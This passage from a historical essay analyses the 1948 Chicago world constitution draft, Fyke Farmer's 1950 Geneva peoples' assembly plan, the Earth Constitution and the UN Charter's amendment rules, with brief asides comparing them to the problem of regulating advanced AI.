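In 1948 the Americans would have had about 6 per cent of the Convention and 9 per cent of the Council. China, Japan and Korea would have had 27 per cent of the Convention but also 9 per cent of the Council. Each American Council seat would have represented 16 million people, and each East Asian seat 72 million. The distortion is worse with today's populations, which would give Russia one regional seat for every 16 million people and India one for every 163 million.

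The Council reflects population more closely than these figures suggest, because the whole Convention chooses each region's nine members from twenty-seven candidates nominated by that region's college. In 1948 Americans would have nominated the American candidates, but about 94 per cent of the delegates choosing among them would have been foreigners. A region could keep people out by not nominating them, but it could not guarantee that its favourites were elected, so nominees would need support from abroad. This is an ingenious way to discourage nationalists, but the US Senate and the Soviet Politburo would probably have disliked it.

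Even counting populations could have caused trouble. *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950*, by the American lawyer Fyke Farmer, uses the same ratio for a different assembly but gives the United States 131 delegates, sixteen fewer than in the table, because it relies on the latest official census, which was out of date. The gap was far wider for China. Estimates in the late 1940s put its population at around 460 million, but its 1953 census counted more than 580 million. The delegates would have had to settle a question affecting about a hundred seats before they could vote on anything.

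The original regions and their seats could not have been changed until about fifteen years after the founding. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in each of the Council, the high court and the Convention. The Convention takes up amendments at its third meeting and then every nine years, and the first of these sessions cannot change the regions or their seats.

### The President, the Grand Tribunal and the Tribune

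In the 1946 broadcast, Tugwell wanted the world's voters to elect the executive directly. Under the final draft, the Convention elects the President instead. A candidate needs a two-thirds majority to win, but if nobody gets one within three ballots, the Convention chooses between the two leading candidates by simple majority. The President serves a single six-year term, and the next President must come from another region.

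McKeon called this executive "muscle-bound". The President can propose laws and veto them, pardon offenders, and appoint the Chancellor, who runs the Cabinet. The President is also Chief Justice and chairs the body that controls the army. The Council can force out the Chancellor and Cabinet with two votes of no confidence at least three months apart, but the President stays in office.

The high court, the Grand Tribunal, has sixty justices sitting in five benches of twelve. Every region has at least one justice on each bench and never more than two. A smaller Supreme Court reviews the benches' decisions. The President appoints the justices for fifteen years, and twelve of them leave every third year, so a President who serves a full term would normally appoint about twenty-four of the sixty. The Council can override a veto with two-thirds of its own members and then a majority of the Tribunal.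 Removing a President takes three-quarters of each body, so sixteen justices could block a removal that the whole Council supported. A majority of the Supreme Court must also find the removal procedure lawful.

The committee saw some of this danger and included sensible precautions for the first six years. Two-thirds of the Council can reject an appointment to the Tribunal, and the first President, who would appoint all sixty justices, cannot overrule the rejection. Later Presidents can, with the support of two-thirds of the justices in office. The Council can also override the first President's vetoes without the Tribunal's help.

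The draft's most original office is the Tribune of the People, "a spokesman for the minorities". The Convention holds a separate ballot for Tribune, and the job goes to whoever comes second. Candidates cannot be from the President's region or have been nominated for President at the same Convention. The Tribune defends individuals and groups against the world government and its member states, and can argue cases before the Grand Tribunal and compel the Supreme Court to reconsider a bench's decision.

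Giving the office to the runner-up is meant to stop the majority from choosing its own critic. If 60 of every 100 delegates support one candidate and 40 support another, the minority's candidate comes second and becomes Tribune. But if the majority splits its votes 31 to 29 between two allies, the minority's candidate comes first with 40, and the ally with 31 takes the office. The minority could respond by moving some votes elsewhere, and the result would then depend on which side better guessed how the other would vote. The rule works best in an assembly without organised parties, and an assembly that elects a world government would probably have them within a few days.

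### The Chamber of Guardians

Articles 35 to 41 put the world's armed forces under a Chamber of Guardians with seven voting members. The President chairs it as "Protector of the Peace". The Council and the Grand Tribunal, meeting together, elect the other six from the Council's members to three-year terms. A former President also attends and may speak but not vote. Serving officers cannot be Guardians, and no region may hold more than two of the seven votes.

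The Chamber appoints a General Staff and an Institute of Technology, and with their help it decides how large and how technically advanced each country's militia may be. Only the world government may keep or manufacture anything beyond those limits. Article 41 covers every weapon, including any invented later, whereas the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, concerned a single technology. The Chamber can adjust a limit as soon as technology changes, without amending the constitution or passing a law.

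To allow that speed, the draft gives hardly anyone else a say. The Council may question the Guardians about general policy but, outside emergencies, may not vote after the discussion. The Guardians' decisions on technical and strategic matters are final, and they may keep them secret. In peacetime the Council's main power over them is that it can reject parts of the defence budget by a simple majority. Removing a Guardian takes the same large majorities as removing a President.

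A Guardian loses office if there is sedition in his nation or region, or if a majority of the Chamber expects it imminently, unless all the other Guardians decide to keep him. Four of the seven members could therefore expel a colleague by predicting a rebellion in his part of the world. The rule is understandable, since a Guardian might pass military secrets to rebels at home. But a region in a bitter dispute with the world government would probably lose its Guardian just when the Chamber was considering using force against it.

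To declare a state of emergency, the Guardians must propose it and two-thirds of both the Council (66 councillors) and the Grand Tribunal (40 justices) must agree. It lasts for up to six months and can be renewed by the same procedure. During an emergency, the government may suspend the rights of citizenship and the freedoms of speech, press, assembly and travel, but not the bans on discrimination, slavery, unfair trials and arbitrary arrest. The Guardians may also propose extraordinary powers for the President, which need the same two majorities and have the same six-month limit. The Guardians may spend extra money without the Council's prior approval, but if the Council later refuses to approve the spending, those responsible face impeachment and prosecution.

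Simple majorities in both bodies can end an emergency early, but only if the Guardians propose it. If the Guardians delay unreasonably, three-quarters of each body (75 councillors and 45 justices) can end it without their proposal. Stopping an emergency against the Guardians' wishes is therefore harder than starting one with their support. The six-month expiry date is a much better check, because 34 councillors or 21 justices can then end the emergency by refusing to renew it.

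On paper these are fairly strong limits, and many national constitutions have weaker ones. But the Council would have to decide whether an emergency was real largely on evidence from the Guardians, who control the secrets. The committee made a plot harder to organise by excluding serving officers and rotating the seats among regions, but it could not ensure that the Guardians would obey a vote against them, because they would hold all the armed force.

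Limits on advanced AI would raise the same problem. Somebody would have to judge which systems were too powerful, revise that judgment often and keep some of the reasons secret. The Chicago draft gives this kind of judgment to seven people, and its main safeguard is making it hard to choose them all from one faction.

### Who was to adopt it

In the preamble, "the people of the earth" have agreed that "the age of nations must end", and "the governments of the nations" have therefore decided to set up the republic and surrender their weapons to it. Article 3 places sovereignty in the people, the source of authority Sieyès would have chosen, but it is governments that found the republic.

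In a 1946 radio broadcast, Tugwell had called for a constitutional convention of the world's people. He thought the UN was unsuitable because its delegates could not change the constitutions of the countries that sent them. But by 1948, according to Bravo, the draft called on the UN to carry out the plan. It also gave the UN Assembly a small part in setting up the first government, by letting it decide which organisations could nominate candidates for the eighteen additional seats in the first Council.

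The last three articles, 45 to 47, deal with ratification and the preparatory period. Article 4 has delegates vote as individuals rather than as national blocs, except in cases covered by Articles 46 and 47. The exception is in square brackets, which the committee generally used for provisions that applied only at the start. National delegations therefore seem to have been meant to vote as blocs on at least some founding questions. If so, the committee had accepted that people would take part in the founding as citizens of their own countries and could become citizens of the world only afterwards.

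None of this gave any government a reason to begin. When Adler asked about the prospects for adoption, Borgese admitted that there was "not much immediate chance". He hoped the text would work like the Atlantic Charter of 1941, a statement of Allied aims that he thought weak and contradictory but that had still influenced the course of the war. He thought a good world charter might help to prevent the next war or, if it did not, be of use to the survivors. A finished draft would at least save time in a crisis, and Elster observes that people seldom write new constitutions until a crisis forces them to.

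### Niebuhr's objection and the replies

In "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949, Niebuhr argued that a government cannot create the community it needs in order to govern. People obey laws mostly because they belong to a society whose sense of justice the laws roughly express. The police can deal with the few who disobey because most people support them, but they cannot hold a society together when large parts of it reject one another. Niebuhr saw some beginnings of a world community in trade, the common fear of atomic war and a faint sense of moral obligation, but thought them much too weak to support a government. A constitution would not strengthen them, and a world government that tried to rule without them would have to be a tyranny.

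Niebuhr had already published much of this argument in *The Nation*. According to Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he held that communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone deliberately set out to change them. He thought Americans tended to miss this because their own country seemed to have started with a contract. He also remarked that "a great deal of enthusiasm for world government is explicitly anti-Russian". This probably annoyed the committee, which had set out to write something the Russians could sign.

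Richard Fagley made a related complaint in a postwar essay, *World Government vs. World Community*, which a magazine has since republished (Fagley, 2021). He cited the federalists' favourite authority, Hamilton, against them. Hamilton had called the American constitution a necessary compromise among "dissimilar interests and inclinations". Fagley thought that paper constitutions which ignored such differences seemed harmless enough, but that the campaign to turn the UN quickly into a world government did not. He was perhaps too kind to the paper constitutions, since the Chicago committee had left out most of the world's interests and so never had to compromise with them.

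Borgese's best-known answer to doubters was that world government "is necessary; therefore, it is possible". This is a poor argument, because something can be necessary and still impossible. Adler and colleagues also offered a better one, in which Borgese observed that practically every government in the world, including Stalin's, now claimed to be democratic. Even if this was lip service, it showed that mankind had a common political language, which he took as evidence of some common belief. On this view, the community that Niebuhr could not find already existed in an immature form.

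The governments used the same word, "democracy", but meant different things by it, which hid their disagreement. Bravo describes a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 at which a Soviet official, Ivan Maisky, tried to explain the difference. He said the West expected political democracy in Eastern Europe, while Moscow expected social democracy, by which he meant governments open to Soviet guidance.

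Hutchins instead replied that arguing about a world constitution could itself help create a world community. His own committee was a small test of this, with mixed results. Eleven men who had started with very different ideas signed one text. But the first months of debate multiplied their disagreements, and by the end some members were calling McKeon's contributions an attack while he was questioning their intelligence. This happened even though they were professors from the same few universities, with no armies and no voters to answer to.

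Niebuhr did not claim that a world community was impossible. In an earlier book he had written that human freedom lets people build communities "in boundless variety", and Sabella, in *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, finds a note of "hard-won hope" in that book's conclusion. Niebuhr and Hutchins disagreed mainly about whether world community had to come before world government. Niebuhr seems to have been right, at least about the armed forces. People may put up with a distant authority that runs the post or sets standards for shipping, and may come to trust it over time, but the Chicago draft required the Russians and the Americans to trust seven Guardians with every serious weapon from the first day.

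### Reception, and a constitution for the oceans

According to *Time*, the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who had campaigned to keep America out of the Second World War, once telephoned Hutchins to ask what world government was, saying he might support it if he knew. Hutchins told him to call back in about two years. The committee published its draft constitution in March 1948 in its journal, *Common Cause*. The *Saturday Review of Literature* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted it, and according to Bravo, over a million copies eventually circulated in forty languages.

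Many people read the draft, but no government acted on it. Newspapers in both the United States and the Soviet Union attacked it, and the UN never seriously considered it. In 1951 Hutchins left the university, which stopped paying for the journal. Wadlow notes that there was never a second draft, although the committee had called the first one preliminary. The historian John Boyer later described the draft as "little more than an interesting historic footnote". The University of Chicago Magazine (1995) was more generous in its introduction to Boyer's article, saying that the plan "reads a bit like prophecy".

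The case for calling the draft prophetic rests on two features. It built its government on regions at a time when, as Wadlow points out, the European Union was only an idea and most of the later members of the African Union were colonies. It also planned a Syndical Senate, an advisory body for trade unions, professional associations and similar groups, which Wadlow sees as an early recognition of the role non-governmental organisations now play at the UN. Both resemblances are real, but there is no sign that anyone was following the Chicago plan. The committee itself still had admirers in 2006, when a contributor to The Foreign Service Journal hoped that a philanthropist would pay for a similar one to write a new UN Charter.

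The draft's clearest link to later work is Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a daughter of the novelist Thomas Mann and the wife of Giuseppe Borgese until his death in 1952. Hutchins later founded the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, which reissued the draft, with essays on its main offices, as *A Constitution for the World* (Borgese, Hooker and colleagues, 1965). This time the authors included women, among them Mann Borgese and Gertrude Hooker. Three years later the Center produced an unofficial constitution for the oceans.

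In *A First Step*, written in the early 1970s, Elisabeth Mann Borgese argues that the sea was a better place to start than the UN. Malta had proposed in 1967 that the UN create an international authority for the oceans, whose wealth would be the common heritage of mankind. The negotiations soon raised the same questions as a world constitution would, such as who owns resources, how to represent many small states and a few large ones, and how to control technology. Changing the UN would be harder because it already had powerful defenders. The oceans belonged to nobody, and she thought vested interests in them were still limited. If a constitution worked there, governments could copy it elsewhere.

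She also had a new answer to Niebuhr's question about community, though she did not address it to him. Political communities, she wrote, had united under a conqueror or against an outside enemy. A conqueror was unlikely to unite the world, and she did not want to wait for invaders from space. She believed people were now coming together to protect the environment from themselves. This argument is more persuasive than "necessary; therefore, possible", because it describes something governments were doing. They had already signed treaties on Antarctica and outer space.

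The ocean negotiations began in 1973 and ended with a treaty in 1982. The treaty created an international authority for the deep seabed, which is more than the Chicago committee achieved. It also gave coastal states control over resources up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, an area that includes most of the world's valuable fisheries and offshore oil. The United States objected to the rules on seabed mining and did not join. Governments were willing to share the part of the ocean that was not yet worth much to them, but advanced AI is already worth a great deal to those who control it.

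## Assemblies called without governments: Geneva 1950 and the Earth Constitution

The Chicago professors had written a constitution but had nobody to adopt it. Henry Usborne, an engineer elected to the House of Commons for Labour in 1945, led the campaign for a peoples' assembly. He wanted to gather the delegates first and let them write the constitution. By 1947, when The Harvard Crimson announced a stop on his American speaking tour, he was planning an unofficial assembly in Geneva in 1950, with one representative for every million people, the ratio the Chicago draft also used. The plan bypassed the UN and the diplomats, and Usborne had started work on it in thirty other countries.

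The newspaper added that he was already planning the election of 88 "English" representatives. That number does not fit the formula, since the whole of Britain had about fifty million people. The item also understated Usborne's age by five years, so the 88 may be a mistake.

The harder question was who would run the elections. According to Farmer, branches of a group called the Crusade for World Government were organising their own ballots in several European countries for the summer of 1950. Their model was the Peace Ballot of 1935, in which volunteers collected the views of more than eleven million people in Britain on the League of Nations. But the Peace Ballot only measured opinion, and nobody had tried to use a private poll to give anyone a public office.

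### A lawyer's way round Washington

Fyke Farmer was a Nashville lawyer with a Yale degree who had started his own firm in 1936, according to SNAC's *Farmer, Fyke*, a chronology taken from the Library of Congress guide to his papers. He wanted official elections in the United States and needed an authority that could lawfully hold them without answering to the national government, so he chose the state legislatures.

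His pamphlet includes a sample bill for them to pass. It begins from the principle that any national power the Constitution does not give the national government stays with the people of the states. Farmer took this to include the power to help found a world government, which the people could therefore use without federal approval. But the Constitution also forbids states to make treaties, or to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. Farmer could have answered that electing people to write a draft is neither, and he would probably have been right as long as it stayed a draft.

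The choice of the states was also shrewd because nearly all the delegates at Philadelphia had owed their seats to state legislatures. A delegate to Geneva with a certificate from the governor of Tennessee would have had much the same credentials as James Madison. The timing looked good too, since forty-four of the forty-eight legislatures were due to meet early in 1949 and the other four in 1950. Farmer thought it would be "a simple matter" for all of them to pass the bill.

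### How the American election would have worked

Farmer divided the 131 American delegates among the states by the method of equal proportions, which Congress uses for seats in the House of Representatives. Every state first gets one seat. Each further seat goes to the state with the largest value of P/√(n(n+1)), where P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it already has. Tennessee had 2.92 million people in 1940, so its value was 2.92 million divided by √6, or 1.19 million, for a third seat, and 2.92 million divided by √12, or 0.84 million, for a fourth. The value that won the last of the 131 seats was between these two, so Tennessee got three delegates.

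The guarantee of at least one delegate per state favoured the smallest states. Nevada would have had one delegate for its 110,000 people, while Tennessee would have had one for about every 970,000. The District of Columbia would also have had a delegate, though it had no legislature to pass the bill. The bill also limited voting to people who could vote for president, which the District's residents could not yet do.

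Under the bill, the states would have voted on the first Monday of May 1950, using their ordinary polling places and election officials. A candidate needed a petition with 500 signatures. Each voter could choose as many candidates as the state had seats, and those with the most votes would win. This system is crude because a party with a bare majority can take all of a state's seats, such as Pennsylvania's nine. Elster later recommended proportional representation for constituent assemblies to avoid such results.

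Farmer's bill let people vote without paying a tax, a clause that would have caused more trouble in the South than anything about world government. Several southern states, including Tennessee, still had a poll tax, which kept many poor people of both races from voting. A legislature in one of those states that passed the bill as written would have been admitting that it could hold an election without the tax.

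The rule Farmer cared about most barred senators, representatives and holders of any federal office "of trust or profit" from serving as delegates. He copied the wording from the U.S. Constitution's rule on presidential electors. He called the rule "of the essence of the Plan", arguing that such officials are tied to official policy by their jobs. Elster objects to letting legislators write constitutions for much the same reason. The rule did not exclude state officials, so the state legislators who passed the bill could have run for the seats it created.

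Farmer wanted every country to elect delegates who had no official connection to a national government, and in June 1948 he wrote to President Truman and to Stalin asking each to endorse this. The rule would have excluded Usborne in Britain. Its meaning would have been unclear in the Soviet Union, where the state employed nearly everyone and the Communist Party approved every candidate.

### Paying for it, and making it law

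Delegates were to receive a US senator's salary, then $12,500 a year, plus travel and living expenses. Farmer wanted the states to pay this and a share of the assembly's costs. He expected little help from national governments at the start, so he proposed that the organisers sell bonds. Buyers would pay in dollars or francs and receive the new world currency once a world government issued it. If no world government formed, they would get nothing. Farmer called the bonds "speculative", and their price would have helped show how likely investors thought success was. If investors would pay only two dollars for a promise of a hundred, they probably would not have put the chance of success much above 2 per cent.

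The assembly could stay in session as long as it needed to reach agreement, but its constitution would have no legal force in the United States until the American people and the people of enough other nations had ratified it. The assembly would decide how many nations were enough. For American ratification, the assembly would send the text to Congress, which would call a special convention of state delegates, apportioned by population. Federal officials could not be delegates there either. A majority of all the delegates would decide, provided that two-thirds of the states had someone present.

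The plan still depended on the national government it had been designed to avoid. Farmer's bill applied to Congress for this convention under Article V of the US Constitution, which obliges Congress to call one if two-thirds of the states, then thirty-two, ask for it. But an Article V convention can only propose amendments, which then need the approval of three-quarters of the states. Farmer's convention would itself have ratified the world constitution, and delegates from the ten largest states could have supplied the majority. Like the Philadelphia delegates, he was changing the rule for ratification while relying on existing institutions to carry it out. Their Congress was willing to pass their draft on, but he was asking for help from a Congress whose members he had just described as too biased to take part.

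Farmer expected that elections in many countries, and then the sight of the assembly at work, would create a "moral opinion" that would eventually win over national officials. Public opinion also gave the Paris deputies their power in 1789, but they had a crowd behind them, and Farmer expected opinion to be enough without one.

### What happened at Geneva

The Peoples' World Convention, as the meeting came to be called, opened in Geneva on 30 December 1950 and closed on 5 January 1951. Its sponsors included Albert Einstein, Albert Camus, Thomas Mann, John Steinbeck, Yehudi Menuhin and the Indian philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan.

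At one delegate per million people, a full assembly would have had about 2,500 members. *One Worlders* (Wofford 1955), a survey of the movement for the Harvard student newspaper, reported that Tennessee "actually sent two delegates" but that attendance was very poor. SNAC's chronology lists Farmer as a delegate, so he was presumably one of the two. Wofford's wording suggests that they had some official standing, but he does not say whether Tennessee's voters elected them or whether the state had passed anything like Farmer's bill. Tennessee was one delegate short of its quota, and Wofford names no other state or country that sent anyone.

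The usual attendance figure is 500 people from 45 countries. The two accounts are compatible if most of those present were supporters of world government whom nobody had elected. Such a group could hold a good conference, but Farmer's whole argument depended on delegates having a mandate from voters.

The meeting produced no constitution. Wofford describes it as an embryonic convention whose participants still hoped to convene the real assembly later. He writes that their movement, which tried to bypass national governments, was "largely ignored".

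The Korean War had also made the plan harder to carry out. When Usborne toured America in 1947, the United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling, but neither was at war with the other's allies. By December 1950 American and Chinese soldiers were fighting in Korea, and Seoul fell to the Chinese and North Koreans the day before the Geneva meeting closed. A state legislator who voted to send delegates to write a constitution with the Communist powers would have had to defend that vote at the next election. Wofford thought the Cold War had driven some federalists to give up constitution-writing altogether. Stringfellow Barr, who had signed the Chicago draft, was by then campaigning for an international agency to develop poor countries.

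### From Denver to Interlaken

A small group of Americans who had worked on the Geneva project continued it. In the late 1950s they included the economist Thane Read and a Colorado couple, Philip and Margaret Isely. They changed the plan so that the new assembly would admit delegates from national governments as well as delegates of the peoples. A government could then join without having to accept that it had no right to be there.

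In 1958 Read began collecting signatures for a "Call to all nations", an appeal for governments to send delegates to a world constitutional convention. By 1963 about a thousand people from 55 countries had signed, including Martin Luther King, Bertrand Russell, the chemist Linus Pauling and two serving presidents, Francisco Orlich of Costa Rica and Ayub Khan of Pakistan. The presidents' signatures did not commit their countries to anything, and neither country ever ratified the constitution that came out of the campaign.

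Philip Isely ran the organisation from Denver. It held its first preparatory congress at a hotel there in September 1963, with 126 participants from 15 countries. Josué de Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Geneva and a well-known writer on hunger, chaired it. At a second congress, in Milan in 1965, the participants argued about whether delegates of governments or of peoples should have more power. They settled the dispute by planning two bodies that would meet side by side, a convention for the governments and a parliament for the peoples. The organisation took the name World Constitution and Parliament Association (WCPA) in 1966.

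Both opened at Interlaken in Switzerland on 27 August 1968 and moved to the small German town of Wolfach a week later. About 200 people came from 27 countries, with the largest groups from the United States, France, India, Britain, Switzerland and West Germany. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the week before prevented the Czechoslovak and other East European participants from coming. Neither the Soviet Union nor China was represented.

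The organisers called the participants delegates, and so do most accounts of these meetings. The best-known people at Interlaken were Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whom the Nazis had imprisoned; the French priest Abbé Pierre; Elisabeth Mann Borgese; and Max Habicht, who had opened the Montreux congress twenty-one years earlier. None of them is known to have been elected to attend. The participants were people who had heard of the meeting, agreed with its purpose and could get to Switzerland. That is a reasonable way to fill a conference, but it leaves out the people an assembly most needs to hear from, those with something to lose from a world government and those who have never thought about it.

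Meeting without governments also makes agreement too easy. Small and large states fought for weeks at Philadelphia because each delegation had to answer to its own state. At Wolfach an American and an Indian participant might disagree about voting rules, but neither could offer his country's consent or threaten to withhold it.

### The Constitution for the Federation of Earth

The meeting at Wolfach set up a commission, chaired by Isely, to write a constitution. South Asian lawyers did much of the drafting over the next few years. They included D. M. Spencer of Bombay, T. P. Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka and Syed Mohammed Husain, later a judge of the Supreme Court of Bangladesh. In this respect the project improved on the Chicago committee, which had no members from Asia. A second assembly adopted the Constitution for the Federation of Earth at Innsbruck, Austria, in 1977. A third met in Sri Lanka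 in the winter of 1978–79, and a fourth amended the text in Portugal in 1991.

The constitution creates a World Parliament with three houses. The House of Peoples has 1,000 members, directly elected from districts of roughly equal population. The House of Nations gives each country one seat, a second if it has at least ten million people, and a third if it has at least a hundred million. The other two houses choose the 200 members of the House of Counsellors from people nominated by universities and scientific academies. A Presidium of five people from different parts of the world heads the executive, and its members take turns as President for a year each. The executive cannot veto laws or dissolve the Parliament.

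At today's world population, each district for the House of Peoples would have about 8.3 million people. India would have about 177 of the 1,000 seats, China 170, the United States 42 and Russia 17. In the House of Nations, each of these four countries would have three seats, as many as three island states of 100,000 people each would have together. These are defensible ways to represent humanity, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, would together have only 59 seats in the House of Peoples and six in the House of Nations, and the Parliament's central task would be to take those weapons away.

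The Earth Constitution gives the world government no army, whereas the Chicago draft relied on seven Guardians with overwhelming force. The world police may carry only the weapons they need to arrest individuals, which follows from Hamilton's principle that law should act on persons. This avoids the danger that the Guardians would seize power, and such a force would probably frighten nobody, but it could not arrest anyone whom a well-armed state chose to protect. The constitution depends on national disarmament even more than the Chicago draft did, and it offers less to a government that fears its neighbour will cheat.

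The text also provides for an agency to assess new technology and its effects on the environment. A government under this constitution could presumably have used the agency to examine advanced AI, though it would have learned little without the companies' cooperation.

### Ratification in stages

Under Article 17, a country ratifies in two steps. Its legislature gives preliminary approval by a simple majority, and its voters then give final approval in a referendum in which at least a quarter of those eligible must take part. The world government forms gradually as more countries join.

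The first stage can begin when twenty-five countries with more than 100,000 people each have given at least preliminary approval. The twenty-five smallest countries that qualify together have about ten million people, roughly one in 800 of the world's population. Voters in 100 of the 1,000 electoral districts can also start the first stage by referendum, even if no country has ratified. The second stage requires approval by half the world's countries, with half its people, and the final stage requires 80 per cent of the countries, with 90 per cent of the people.

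The low first threshold is sensible if the aim is to get started. Philadelphia's nine-state rule had the same purpose, and the holdouts joined later because staying out would have hurt them. New York, for example, would have been cut off between its neighbours. The United States and China would much less clearly lose anything by staying out of a federation of twenty-five countries the size of Tonga or Malta. Starting with 100 districts instead would usually require the cooperation of the governments whose refusal made the referendum necessary, because in most places they print the ballots, keep the voters' roll and count the votes.

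The final threshold is demanding, but only India and China could each prevent it from being met, because only they have more than a tenth of the world's people. The United States and Russia together have about 6 per cent, so the federation could reach its final stage, with jurisdiction in principle over the whole Earth, while the two largest nuclear powers remained outside it.

The WCPA sent copies of the Earth Constitution to the UN, national governments and universities, and asked for ratification. By 2024, forty-seven years after Innsbruck, no country had ratified it. The Democratic World Federalists, an American group, were still promoting it in their newsletters in November 2026.

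### Laws that bound no one

The WCPA did not always wait for ratification before making law. The Emergency Council of World Trustees, which it organised, met in Santa Barbara, California, from 28 December 1971 to 2 January 1972. The name implied that its members were looking after humanity's interests until there was a world government to do so. Members included R. K. Nehru, once the senior official in India's foreign ministry, and Godey Murahari, an Indian member of parliament. The council issued four decrees. The First Decree for the Protection of Life outlawed nuclear, chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The others concerned a peoples' parliament, a draft constitution and commissions to prepare world laws.

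The first decree was signed by 229 people from 54 countries. The people who came to Santa Barbara were from about half that many countries, so some of the signatures presumably arrived by post. The decree had no court or inspectors to enforce it, and no government had agreed to obey it. The world had about 40,000 nuclear warheads at the time, and the number kept rising for another fifteen years.

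Less than two weeks before the trustees met, the UN General Assembly had endorsed the text of a treaty banning biological weapons, and governments signed it the following April. The Soviet Union signed it too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When the facts came out, other governments used the treaty to demand inspections. They could hold Moscow to the treaty because Moscow had signed it, whereas it had made no promise to the Emergency Council.

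The same problem affects the Provisional World Parliament, which activists have convened from time to time since 1982 under the unratified constitution. It has passed many "world legislative acts", the first of which again outlawed weapons of mass destruction. No government or international body recognises them. If a group met tomorrow and passed an act against dangerous AI systems, it would have the same standing, and the companies building those systems could ignore the act without breaking any law.

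The Chicago committee had been more modest. Wofford reports that its members meant their draft as a seed that might "take a thousand years to grow". The WCPA also published a draft, but it invited people to judge it as a government by issuing decrees and acts, and it has achieved nothing as a government.

### Do founders need permission?

When told that nobody had authorised them, the organisers replied much as Sieyès would have. Farmer argued that only the people could begin a world government, and he expected the UN to be replaced by something better, as the Articles of Confederation had been. On this view, the assemblies of 1787 and 1789 had shown that founders need no permission.

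This argument is logically correct, because a first constitution cannot authorise the people who write it. But it shows only that an assembly can succeed without permission. Many unauthorised assemblies have failed, and people who look for precedents tend to find the ones that worked.

Ireland is a more useful comparison than Philadelphia, because the Irish founders had no permission at all under British law. In the British general election of December 1918, the separatist party Sinn Féin won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Its members refused to go to London. Those who were not in prison or otherwise prevented met in Dublin in January 1919, declared themselves the parliament of an Irish republic and adopted a short constitution. They also sold bonds of the kind Farmer later proposed, which they promised to honour once other countries had recognised the republic and British troops had left. Supporters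 in America alone bought more than five million dollars' worth, and the Irish state later repaid them.

Like Farmer's plan, the Dublin assembly used the existing state's electoral machinery. The British government had counted the votes, so nobody could say that the assembly's members represented only themselves. In the two years after its declaration of January 1919, many Irish people took their disputes to the assembly's courts instead of the British ones, and most local councils outside the north-east transferred their allegiance to it. A guerrilla army also fought the British, and by 1921 Britain preferred negotiating to continuing the war. The declaration would have meant little if people had gone on using the old courts and paying the old authorities.

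Neither the Geneva convention nor the WCPA ever had followers who would obey it over their own governments. Einstein could lend his name, but he still lived under American law, as did everyone else who signed from Princeton or Denver. An assembly with a popular mandate but no army might still have won some obedience of this kind, for example by asking people to refuse military service. But it would have needed that obedience in every major power at about the same time. The Irish had to make only one government give up one territory, whereas a peoples' assembly that won over Britain and France but not the Soviet Union would have left its supporters feeling less safe than before.

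Farmer's plan deserves more respect than its result suggests. If thirty states had passed his bill, around a hundred Americans would have arrived at Geneva with certificates from their governors, and Truman could not easily have called them a private club. Getting states to pass the bill was a hard test, and the plan failed it publicly within two years. The WCPA set itself an easier test by accepting whoever came, so it could hold assemblies for decades without finding out whether voters anywhere wanted what it offered.

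## Turning the United Nations into a world federation

Most federalists of the 1940s preferred to work through governments. They hoped the UN's members would amend the UN Charter, the treaty that created the organisation in 1945, until it worked like a constitution. Amending the Charter is difficult because of which countries have to agree.

### Articles 108 and 109

Article 108 covers ordinary amendments. Two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

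Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. Calling one requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly (currently 129 of 193 members) and any nine of the fifteen Security Council members. The permanent members have no veto at this stage, so nine of the ten elected members could give the Council's approval even if all five permanent members voted against it. At the conference, each country has one vote, and a two-thirds majority can recommend changes. But a change takes effect only after 129 countries ratify it, including all five permanent members.

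Under the UN Charter, countries ratify changes to it "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". For the United States, this would mean a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators could stop a new Charter that the other 192 countries had accepted.

The Philadelphia delegates faced a similar unanimity rule and replaced it with one they could meet, and UN members could try the same. A Democracy Without Borders article on the permanent members' hold over reform suggests that "perhaps there is another way". Willing countries could, for example, sign a new treaty and leave the UN behind, as governments did with the League of Nations when they created the UN. But a new treaty would bind only the countries that signed it, so it could leave out the main nuclear powers, as the Earth Constitution could.

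The ratification rule also protects large populations, which is a better reason for it than preserving the privilege of five countries. The 129 smallest UN members together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so a conference with one vote per country could recommend a world government that most of humanity had not supported. If the permanent members gave up their power to block ratification, large populations would need another safeguard.

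Permanent members sometimes ratify changes they dislike. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, suggests they did so because decolonisation had brought in too many new members to ignore. He adds that the enlargement left the veto unchanged. Later amendments were smaller. One, listed in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, raised the number of Council votes needed to call a review conference from seven to nine, to match the larger Council.

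### The promise made at San Francisco

Article 109 began as a concession to the many small and middle-sized countries that objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference of 1945, where fifty countries negotiated the Charter. The UN reform advocate Sharei writes that the American delegates pacified these critics by offering a way to revise the Charter later. John Foster Dulles, one of those delegates, said afterwards that the others had accepted the Charter only because of a provision "assuring that there would be an opportunity to review it".

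Today's campaigners call this the San Francisco promise. According to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026), an advocacy article, the small countries signed on condition that a review conference would take place within ten years. The wording they accepted guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold one, at a lower threshold than usual. Under the third paragraph of Article 109, if nobody had called a conference before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could then call one.

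The article also describes the veto as a Soviet demand that the United States had opposed, which understates American support for it. Senator Tom Connally, another American delegate, told opponents of the veto that they could go home and report that they had defeated it, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them.

### American support and its collapse

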